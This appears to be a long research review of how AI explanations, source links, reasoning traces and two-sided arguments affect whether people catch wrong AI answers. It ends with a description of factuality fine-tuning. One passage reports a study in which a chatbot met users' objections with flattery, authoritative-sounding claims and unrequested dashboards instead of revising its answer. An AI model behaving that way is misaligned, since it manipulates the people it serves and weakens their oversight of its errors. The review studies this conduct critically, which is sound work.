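Visiting websites did not predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web pages conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results, which makes this finding less surprising. One question asked which man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito instead of a tigress. Consulting another AI tool did predict higher accuracy overall, but when the researchers analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately, this held only where the chatbot was right. Consulting a second tool therefore seems to have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones.

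### Evidence on the same screen

Following a link takes effort, and the linked page may be long. Warren and colleagues removed most of this effort by putting two short evidence documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict on a claim, each of which opened with one click. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three opened none. Convenience probably explains much of the difference from the Theta experiment, though fact-checking may also have made people more careful than trivia did.

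The experiment also compared two kinds of explanation. Verdict explanations cited the passages that supported the AI's conclusion. Uncertainty explanations described which passages agreed or conflicted, and how this raised or lowered the AI's confidence. A third group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Warren and colleagues expected the uncertainty explanations to reduce overreliance.

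| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explanation | 76% | 39% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71% | 32% |
| Verdict and percentage only | 73% | 36% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance. The small differences look more like a change in participants' general willingness to use the AI than in their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because participants used both kinds of verdict less when they saw uncertainty explanations. Some found these explanations confusing.

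Explanations led some people to read the explanation in place of some of the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw an uncertainty explanation and 57% of those who saw a verdict explanation.

Warren and colleagues take their results to mean that explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is available. That is possible, but their experiment had no comparison group without the evidence. In the Theta experiment, adding an explanation to an answer with links still raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. The two results are consistent if evidence reduces overreliance only when people read it, since few of Theta's users did.

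*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives even more detailed evidence. It splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches each to claims in the source papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant findings the answer left out. In a test, 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited two AI drafts of about 300 words on Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations that linked to passages in the papers.

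Average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 with ordinary citations to 3.68 with PaperTrail on a seven-point scale (p = .015). Reliance did not differ significantly (0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, p = .313). Participants found PaperTrail harder to use. The researchers conclude that people became more cautious but kept the AI's text to avoid a demanding task.

However, the study's reliance score doesn't measure whether people accepted errors. It is 1 − D/L, where D is the number of word changes needed to turn the draft into the final text and L is the length of the longer version, ignoring common words. Someone who corrected the one false number in a draft would score almost 1, as would someone who missed it. Someone who rewrote every sentence but kept the false number would score close to 0. PaperTrail may have helped people find errors without making them rewrite more. With only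 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in editing.

### Reading the source or just seeing the link

At least some people must have learned something from the pages Theta linked to, because acceptance of wrong answers fell. Warren and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, that the links acted only as a sign that the answer was credible, because so few people clicked. But an unread link looks much the same under a wrong answer as under a right one, so links that worked only this way should have made people accept more of both. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

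The click records support this, although people chose for themselves whether to click. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time without links. With links, they did so 37.0% of the time if they opened at least one and 24.2% if they opened none. They opened a link in a quarter of these cases, which accounts for a little over half of the total improvement. The rest is harder to explain, but some people may have recognised a web address, and others may not have clicked because they already knew the answer.

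Participants also treated links as a sign of credibility. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised the rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 and people's confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Some participants called missing links a red flag, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking them. So links made answers more persuasive to everyone, but mainly helped the minority who opened them to notice errors.

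This matters most when the source doesn't support the claim, which earlier research cited by Kim and colleagues found to be common in AI search engines. Their own experiment partly tests this case, because an accurate page cannot support a wrong answer. People who opened a link under a wrong answer still got the question wrong 63% of the time. They may have read only part of the page, or the page may have lacked the relevant fact, since the researchers found these links by asking Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct.

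A source page that never mentions a claim in the answer is harder to use than one that contradicts it, because the reader has to search the whole page and then decide what the omission means. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one participant had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The participant found only a couple of tours in the passages, and no mention of eleven, but still judged the claim true, even though ChatGPT had correctly explained that the evidence didn't support it.

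None of these experiments deliberately varied whether the cited page supported the answer. Their results suggest that unsupported citations would do harm, since most people would feel reassured by the link and not open it. Quoting the exact supporting sentence next to each claim would make checking easier, but only if the quotation is genuine and in context. Participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues said that quotations made ChatGPT's explanations convincing even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. An invented source, like those that lawyers have cited in court filings, is in one respect easier to catch than a real page that doesn't support the claim. Anyone who looks up the invented source will fail to find it, but users have to read the real page to discover the problem.

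## Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations on exam problems

Source links are little help in checking a calculation, because usually no page contains the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot to solve a physics problem has to work it out themselves or judge the answer by what the model writes about it. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1, generate a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. On a maths problem, the trace reads like a student's rough notes, with formulas, reconsidered steps and repeated checks.

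A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so the trace influences the answer. But the trace isn't a record of the model's computation, which consists of arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Developers train these models largely by rewarding right final answers, and a trace can lead to a right answer without describing how the model found it. For example, a model might produce an answer because its training data contained a similar exam question, yet write out a derivation from first principles. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites experiments in which models reached right answers after traces that had no meaning for a reader. It also cites evidence that the soundness of a trace is only loosely correlated with the correctness of the answer.

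OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users what appears to be a summary of the trace. Raw traces are long and repetitive. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it named user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding them. A summary is easier to read, but it is further from the model's computation than the raw trace and may leave out the line with the mistake.

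### Judging answers to entrance-exam problems

Palod and colleagues studied how people judge answers they cannot check themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and asked each to judge whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems from JEE-Bench were correct. JEE-Bench is a set of maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so they had some reason to read carefully.

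The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer only.
- The answer with R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace in under 250 words, which another model wrote.
- The answer with a supporting explanation. A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

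One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The trick is to replace x with −x, which turns 1/(1 + eˣ) into 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and leaves the rest unchanged. The two fractions add up to 1, so the answer is half the integral of x² cos x over the same range, or π²/4 − 2. R1 got this right. Its trace goes through the trick twice, works out the remaining integral line by line, and ends with notes on how to format the answer. The summary describes the trick but skips the remaining integral, mentioning only "the necessary calculations". In the two-sided explanation, the case against the answer lists only mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve the integral, because R1 hadn't made any.

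The main measure was "false trust", which Palod and colleagues define as the share of answers judged correct that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| What participants saw | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% |
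| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% |

The researchers conclude in their abstract that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. They write that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own table doesn't support this, since false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute that group's high false trust to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. That is probably true, but the other groups knew no more about physics, so if they did better, they must have got something useful from the explanations.

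### What the traces changed

False trust can fall because people accept fewer wrong answers or because they accept more right ones. Two other figures that Palod and colleagues report can be used to separate these effects. Precision is the share of answers judged correct that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people judged correct. Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so the share of wrong answers that people accepted is recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. For the answer-only group, this is 60.9% × 46.7 ÷ 53.3, or 53.4%. The last column of the table gives d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

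| What participants saw | Precision | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55.3% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 56.2% | 0.32 |
| Supporting explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

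The acceptance rates that the paper reports directly differ from these by less than 1.5 points. By the reported rates, people accepted 54.2% of wrong answers with no explanation and 54.0% with the trace, so the trace made almost no difference to overreliance. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, which reduced both underreliance and false trust.

People who saw the trace judged answers as accurately as people who saw two-sided explanations and were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they accepted more answers. With two-sided explanations, people judged 57.3% of answers correct, the same share as with no explanation, but the answers they accepted were more often right. If these acceptance rates held for other AI systems, people would make more correct judgements with the trace than with two-sided explanations whenever the AI was right more than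 about half the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, they would judge 73% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with two-sided explanations, but they would judge 90% correctly by accepting every answer.

Supporting explanations come closest to what the abstract describes. They raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5. Kim and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they added explanations to trivia answers.

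All of these differences are uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues compared every condition with the two-sided explanation in a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems:

- People who saw a supporting explanation had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = .017).
- People who saw only the answer had 0.72 times the odds of judging correctly (p = .032).
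- People who saw the trace did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .933) or in accepting wrong answers (p = .139).

Even the two significant results are fragile. In the paper's simpler comparison, the 7.3-point gain in accuracy from two-sided explanations over the answer alone has a 95% confidence interval of −2.6 to 17.0 points. The researchers report no test of the reasoning trace against the answer alone. A rough test that treats every judgement as independent gives p ≈ .03 for the rise in acceptance of right answers but only p ≈ .13 for the improvement in discrimination. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the evidence may be weaker than these p-values suggest.

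The results also depended on what participants thought they knew. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation, 58.9% with the reasoning trace and 56.7% with a two-sided explanation. Two-sided explanations did best (64.0%) on problems that participants thought they might solve with more time. When participants said they knew the answer, they judged 80% of answers correctly without an explanation, and neither type of explanation improved on that. The researchers did not test any of these differences for statistical significance, and the groups are small.

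### Traces that people could follow

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of supporting explanations and 56.5% of traces. Yet the traces were the better guide to how R1 reached its answers, because V3 wrote the supporting explanations without seeing R1's trace.

The percentages in the paper are detailed enough to recover how people treated right and wrong answers in each case.

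| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people felt they had followed the trace, they accepted nearly every answer and hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. They told them apart much better when they found the trace unhelpful. This looks like the first kind of substitution, in which a reader takes a good performance as proof of sound reasoning. Palod and colleagues suspect familiar problem-solving phrases persuade readers that the model has solved the problem. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

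If the pattern is real, making traces easier to read could remove confusion, one of the few signals that something was wrong. The results for summaries support this only weakly. People found them helpful somewhat more often than the traces (64.0%) and discriminated less well, but neither difference is large for groups of this size.

### What an opposing argument adds

Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 11 points and of right answers by 6 or 7, compared with supporting explanations. Discrimination between right and wrong answers rose only from 0.46 to 0.54. Most of the difference came from the opposing arguments cancelling the extra willingness to accept answers that supporting explanations had created.

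The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People told ChatGPT's correct answers from its wrong ones about equally well with arguments for both sides as with its usual explanation (d′ was about 0.75 in both cases), so the opposing arguments only made them less inclined to agree with ChatGPT.

This is still useful when an AI is often wrong or its errors are serious. The quality of the opposing argument also matters. In the integral example, a reader who couldn't do the calculation couldn't tell a hypothetical mistake from a real one. *Adjust for Trust* describes showing counter-arguments only to people who appear to trust the AI too much.

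### Planted flaws in the reasoning

Palod and colleagues measured whether people judged the final answer correctly. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people notice bad reasoning. They showed each of 800 crowd workers one picture with a short description of a social situation, a step-by-step explanation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

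| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught most contradictions and fabrications, which are visible in the text, but missed six in ten omitted steps. Some may have thought the omitted step too obvious to need stating. The questionnaire asked them directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, so people reading a chatbot's answer normally would probably notice fewer errors.

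Missing steps are also the most common flaw in practice. When Park and colleagues collected explanations from six AI models, an AI judge found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them. Automatic checking is only a partial remedy, because an AI checker told to look for missing steps found 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound explanations.

Participants who missed a flaw rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 from people who had read a sound explanation and well above the 1.99 from those who reported a flaw. People who saw nothing wrong would be expected to trust the system this much, so the ratings don't show that trust made them careless. Disagreement with the verdict could also have prompted the scrutiny, since people who disagree with a moral judgement have more reason to look for mistakes in the argument for it. Agreement and error reports were negatively correlated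 (r = −0.29), which fits either account.

Park and colleagues also varied the wording, adding phrases such as "it is evident that" to make an explanation sound confident, or "might" and "perhaps" to make it sound tentative. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of confident explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of tentative ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. The researchers take this to mean that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But participants reported errors in about 58% of flawed explanations, so these lower averages seem to include sound explanations too. Confident wording may therefore have made people more reluctant to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at finding real ones.

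### Turning up the persuasion

If confident phrasing makes people check less carefully, openly persuasive explanations might do more harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants used a table of facts, such as age and education, to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time, either alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

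The researchers had predicted that stronger persuasion would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .44), and only the neutral explanations clearly increased reliance (p = .03). Extremely persuasive explanations mostly slowed people down, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase in reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence for this result. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by only two points, which the experiment could easily have missed. There is stronger evidence that a plain, reasonable-sounding explanation won agreement at least as well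 as an aggressively persuasive one, so developers cannot solve the problem by toning down the language.

### Where explanations worked

The best result for explanations comes from *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested university students on LSAT logic questions and on visual puzzles where they picked the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. In the main experiments, each student answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. Students earned 10 shekels (roughly $3) per correct answer.

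On the visual puzzles, explanations from a language model improved students' scores only slightly. Students who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%, those who also read an explanation scored 57.0%, and those who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option scored 60.5%. When the AI was wrong, students chose the right figure only 16.2% of the time with an explanation, compared with 37.5% with the probabilities. The differences in recovery between the conditions were not statistically significant (p = .055), although the claim that explanations stop people from recovering from AI errors is based on them.

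A smaller experiment with 27 students also counts against the claim. The students first saw the AI's answer, then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation or heatmap. Overall, the explanations made them more confident without changing their accuracy.

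The LSAT results were very different.

| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Right answer found when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by LSAT experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, students accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They scored well above the AI's own accuracy of 60%, which few groups in other experiments managed. The differences in accuracy were significant (p < .001), but each group had only 20 people and the results on wrong answers come from only four questions.

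Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on the LSAT. The explanations may account for some of the difference, because Bansal's team gave wrong options equally polished arguments, whereas a model's explanation of its own mistake may expose the flaw. Students in the newer experiment also had more reason to look for flaws, with about $3 at stake on each question. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems, while explanations of visual puzzles have to be translated back into shapes. They acknowledge that the two tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities, which on the LSAT were often very high for wrong answers.

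Checking an explanation also takes less outside knowledge on the LSAT than on the JEE problems. An LSAT passage contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a patient student can compare the explanation with the text and find the faulty step. A school-leaver reading a physical chemistry derivation for a JEE problem may have nothing to compare it with.

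## Innovation screening at MIT Solve with and without AI rationales

Unlike entrance-exam problems, many decisions at work have no right answer, and people often have to make them quickly. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) studied one such decision in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* at MIT Solve, a platform that runs yearly competitions for ventures with a social purpose and offers up to $1 million in funding.

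Lane and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners applied a standard rubric and decided whether each entry was good enough to reach the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning facts could settle them, and others were subjective and called for opinion or intuition. Of the screeners, 72 counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community screeners.

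There were three conditions:

- The entry alone.
- The entry with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail it.
- The entry with the recommendation and a written rationale.

The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these conditions and gave them a random selection of entries. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, about 13 per person and 63 per entry. GPT-4's rationales were explanations supporting its recommendations, not records of how it had reached them.

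### How often people followed GPT-4

The main result of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is that evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation. However, the abstract of a working paper with the same title, reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), gives the increase as 19 percentage points rather than 19%.

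The 19% increase in agreement seems to be in percentage points. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's blog post from August 2026, gives agreement rates of 54% for people without AI, who never saw the recommendations, and roughly 75% in both AI conditions, a gap of about 21 points. A relative increase of 19% would have raised agreement from 54% to only 64%.

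Without AI, people disagreed with GPT-4's recommendation in 46% of their decisions. If seeing the recommendation led few people to decide against it, the recommendations changed a little under half of those decisions.

In the 2024 paper, evaluators in the two AI conditions were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than evaluators without AI. Seeing a rationale did not significantly change how often people followed GPT-4's recommendations to pass an entry or to fail it on objective grounds. But when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The results were similar for experts and community screeners.

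This pattern could arise because some objections are easier to check than others. If GPT-4 flags an entry for lacking a working prototype, for example, the evaluator can look for one in the application, with or without a rationale. The application can't settle whether an idea is original enough, so a well-written argument may sway the evaluator's decision.

### What counted as a correct decision

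Agreeing with GPT-4 is a problem only when GPT-4 is wrong, and none of the 2024 paper's research questions were about whether decisions were correct. In the paper, Lane and colleagues argued that creative ideas have no correct verdict to compare decisions with, and that the quality of these ideas is often hard to measure even after they have been implemented.

The later versions compare the evaluators' decisions with in-depth assessments by experts (four of them, according to Okoone). Rejecting an entry that the experts thought should advance counted as a false negative, and passing one that they would have rejected counted as a false positive.

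Four people's opinions are an unreliable standard for any single entry, especially since a panel of four can split evenly. They are more reliable for comparing the three conditions, because the same panel judged the same entries in each. Random mistakes by the panel would shrink differences between the conditions but would not tend to create them. If the panel misjudged a fifth of the entries at random, a real 10-percentage-point difference in accuracy would appear as 6 points.

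Systematic differences between the expert panel and the evaluators would matter more. The evaluators applied a minimum standard in a first round, while the experts assessed the entries in depth. An entry with an exciting idea might fail a requirement in the rubric and still impress the experts. GPT-4's recommendation to reject it would then count as wrong, and so would the decision of an evaluator who followed that recommendation, even though both had applied the rubric properly.

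The benchmark can therefore support the claim that rationales led people to reject entries these experts would have kept, but not the claim that those ventures would have succeeded.

### Productive overrides

The researchers call it a "productive override" when an evaluator rejects a wrong recommendation. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi gave figures for entries that experts rated highly but GPT-4 recommended failing. Evaluators overrode GPT-4 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time when they also saw a rationale. Acceptance of these wrong rejections therefore tripled, from 20% to 60%.

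Even the 60% is lower than the 78% of wrong trivia answers that people accepted from the fictional chatbot Theta when it gave no explanation or links. But the MIT Solve evaluators could read the whole application, and these were the entries that experts found most convincing. The podcast doesn't say how often people without AI passed the same entries. If they also did so 80% of the time, the bare recommendation did no harm, but it did some if their rate was higher, such as 95%.

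Ayoubi's figures are round numbers from a conversation, and they probably rest on few entries. GPT-4 could have wrongly rejected only some of the 48 entries, and if the conditions were equally common, each entry received about 21 decisions per condition. A few unusually persuasive rationales could have caused much of the drop.

The drop could still be consistent with Okoone's report that people agreed with GPT-4 about equally often in both AI conditions. If wrong rejections made up 5% of all recommendations, a 40-point rise in agreement with them would raise overall agreement by only two points. An organisation that monitored how often its staff agreed with the AI would hardly notice the change.

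People who override the AI less often also make fewer mistaken overrides. Okoone reports that rationales reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives. If four out of five of the AI's rejections are right, a 10-point rise in compliance with the right ones would offset the 40-point rise in compliance with the wrong ones.

It would still be a bad trade in a first round of screening, because a good entry that fails is usually out for good, while a weak one that passes will be reviewed again. The researchers think rationales are better suited to work such as fraud detection and compliance screening, where an organisation may prefer to investigate too many cases rather than too few.

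### How the reading changed

The published versions draw increasingly negative conclusions about rationales.

| Version | What the researchers compared | Conclusion about rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | How often people followed GPT-4, by type of criterion and by number of mouse clicks | People followed GPT-4 more on subjective criteria, but those who engaged more with its objective rejections overrode it more |
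| 2025 | Agreement with GPT-4, and decisions against expert assessments | Both AI conditions beat no AI, and rationales brought no further improvement |
| 2026 | Correct decisions, false positives, false negatives and productive overrides | Recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not |

In 2024, Lane and colleagues used mouse clicks to measure people's engagement with the recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. Lane and colleagues took this as a sign of increased scrutiny. When the grounds were subjective, people who clicked more agreed with GPT-4 more, particularly without a rationale. A conference version by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) stressed the importance of training people to interact with AI. By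 2025, the title referred to a "paradox" instead of a possible "advantage".

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest version: "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". This analysis and the 2024 one answer different questions, though their findings sound like opposites.

The newer analysis is better evidence of what rationales do than the 2024 analysis, because it compares randomly assigned conditions and counts only overrides that the expert panel would endorse. The 2024 analysis compared people who clicked more with people who clicked less, and it treated all overrides alike, whether or not they were mistakes. People chose how much to click, and the researchers acknowledged that someone who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked around to find reasons for overriding it.

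Both findings can be true, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that when people see a wrong recommendation without a rationale, half of them look into it closely and override it 90% of the time, while the other half override it 70% of the time. The overall override rate is then 80%. With a rationale, only a fifth look closely. They still override it 90% of the time, but the rest do so only 27.5% of the time, so the overall rate falls to 40%. Close engagement now makes a bigger difference to the override rate, as in the 2024 paper, yet the rationale has halved the number of overrides.

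Whether people stopped checking is harder to establish. On a subjective question, an evaluator could read the rationale, return to the application and sincerely change their mind. The panel would still count the decision as an error, even though the evaluator had reasoned about it. In the 2025 version, people agreed more when rationales were persuasive and consistent across criteria. This could mean that people treat coherent text as proof of sound judgement, but a careful reader would also prefer a coherent argument.

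The claim about decision quality also changed. In 2025, both AI conditions outperformed people working alone, but in the newest version only the recommendation without a rationale does. This may be because decision quality was measured differently. In the podcast, Ayoubi described comparing the experts' grades for entries that people passed with those for entries that people failed, whereas Okoone describes classifying each decision as correct, a false positive or a false negative. A modest benefit could be statistically significant on one measure and not on the other.

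*When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a Computerworld article reposted by APH Networks, concludes that people did better when the AI gave no reason. This claim is stronger than the result alone supports, because an improvement in one condition and no clear improvement in the other do not prove that the two conditions differ.

All of these versions report on the same 228 people and 48 entries, so they count as one experiment. The researchers probably chose to measure productive overrides after seeing the data, since the measure doesn't answer any of the questions they posed in 2024. But Ayoubi says they had expected rationales to help people think, so they weren't looking for this result. The result also agrees with the laboratory experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which written explanations raised reliance somewhat without making decisions more accurate.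 The safest conclusion is that rationales didn't help people judge the entries. The evidence that the rationales did harm is weaker and comes mainly from GPT-4's wrong rejections.

### Arguing with the model

At MIT Solve, the rationale was a fixed text. People using a chatbot can question its reasoning, but doing so may not be a better way to expose mistakes. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in MIT Sloan Management Review, studied more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried this. According to a summary by State of AI, when the consultants checked facts, objected or pointed out an inconsistency, the model argued harder for its conclusion instead of revising it. It added flattery, authoritative-sounding comparisons and dashboards nobody had asked for. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

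This describes how the model behaved, not how often the consultants gave in. Other models may back down more easily, even when their first answer was right. One participant in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues did reach a right answer by questioning ChatGPT.

Still, the finding is a warning for people who check a chatbot's answer by asking the chatbot about it. Yazan and colleagues found that this was more common among those who trusted chatbots most. A model can usually argue for a wrong conclusion as easily as for a right one, so its further arguments are not an independent check. Asking for something that can be verified elsewhere, such as the page of the application that a claim is based on, helps more.

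### Explanation and oversight in EU law

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes the European Union's AI Act as relying on the premise that a human stays in control. Three of its articles deal with explanation and oversight of high-risk AI systems:

- Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations.
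- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

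A competition for health ventures probably falls outside the high-risk category, but screening job applicants falls within it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the other two, so the postponement may not cover it.

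None of these articles requires a chatbot to write an argument for each recommendation. An employer might add one anyway, because it looks like transparency under Article 13 and seems to help the reviewer under Article 14. If the MIT Solve result carries over to hiring, these arguments would make reviewers less likely to override the AI when it wrongly rejects a good candidate, even though they would still have the power to do so.

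Article 86 serves rejected applicants, who need an explanation after the decision in order to challenge it. Giving them one doesn't require the reviewer to read the AI's rationale before deciding. A rationale that merely sounds plausible would also be a poor explanation for the applicant, because it may not describe why the AI recommended rejection or why the reviewer agreed.

The experiment doesn't justify removing every explanation. On objective criteria, rationales did not make people follow GPT-4 significantly more often, and a reviewer who reads that an applicant lacks a required licence knows exactly what to check. The researchers also suggest showing reasons both for and against an entry. But in the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, two-sided explanations mostly made people less willing to agree with the AI rather than better at spotting its errors.

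An employer can test whether rationales help in its own system by giving reviewers some past applications on which it knows the AI's recommendation was wrong and some on which it was right. Only half of the reviewers would see the rationales, and the employer would compare how often each half overrides the AI.

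## Fine-tuning models for factual accuracy

Factuality fine-tuning rewards a model for claims that pass a fact check. It is meant to remove errors before users see them, whereas explanations and source links leave the errors in place and rely on users to find them.

Checking claims by hand is too slow for factuality fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one model-written biography. They therefore automated the whole process and tested it on two versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models.

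### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Their method has five steps before the training itself:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Tian and colleagues collected ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 200 medical conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
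3. A program scores each claim. In one version of the method, a small fact-checking model looks for support in Wikipedia. In the other, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, the Llama model answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
4. The answer's score is the average over its claims.
5. The program compares every two answers to the same prompt and marks the one with the higher score as preferred. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs.

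The version without Wikipedia takes fewer resources, but it measures how consistently the model answers a question, not whether the claim is true. If the model answers 1955 in 18 of 20 samples, a claim of 1951 in the biography still scores 90%. The model's consistent answer may also be wrong.

The researchers then train the model on the pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

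L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the other one (w and l stand for "win" and "lose").
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The θ stands for the model's internal weights, which training changes.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
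- β is a positive number. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
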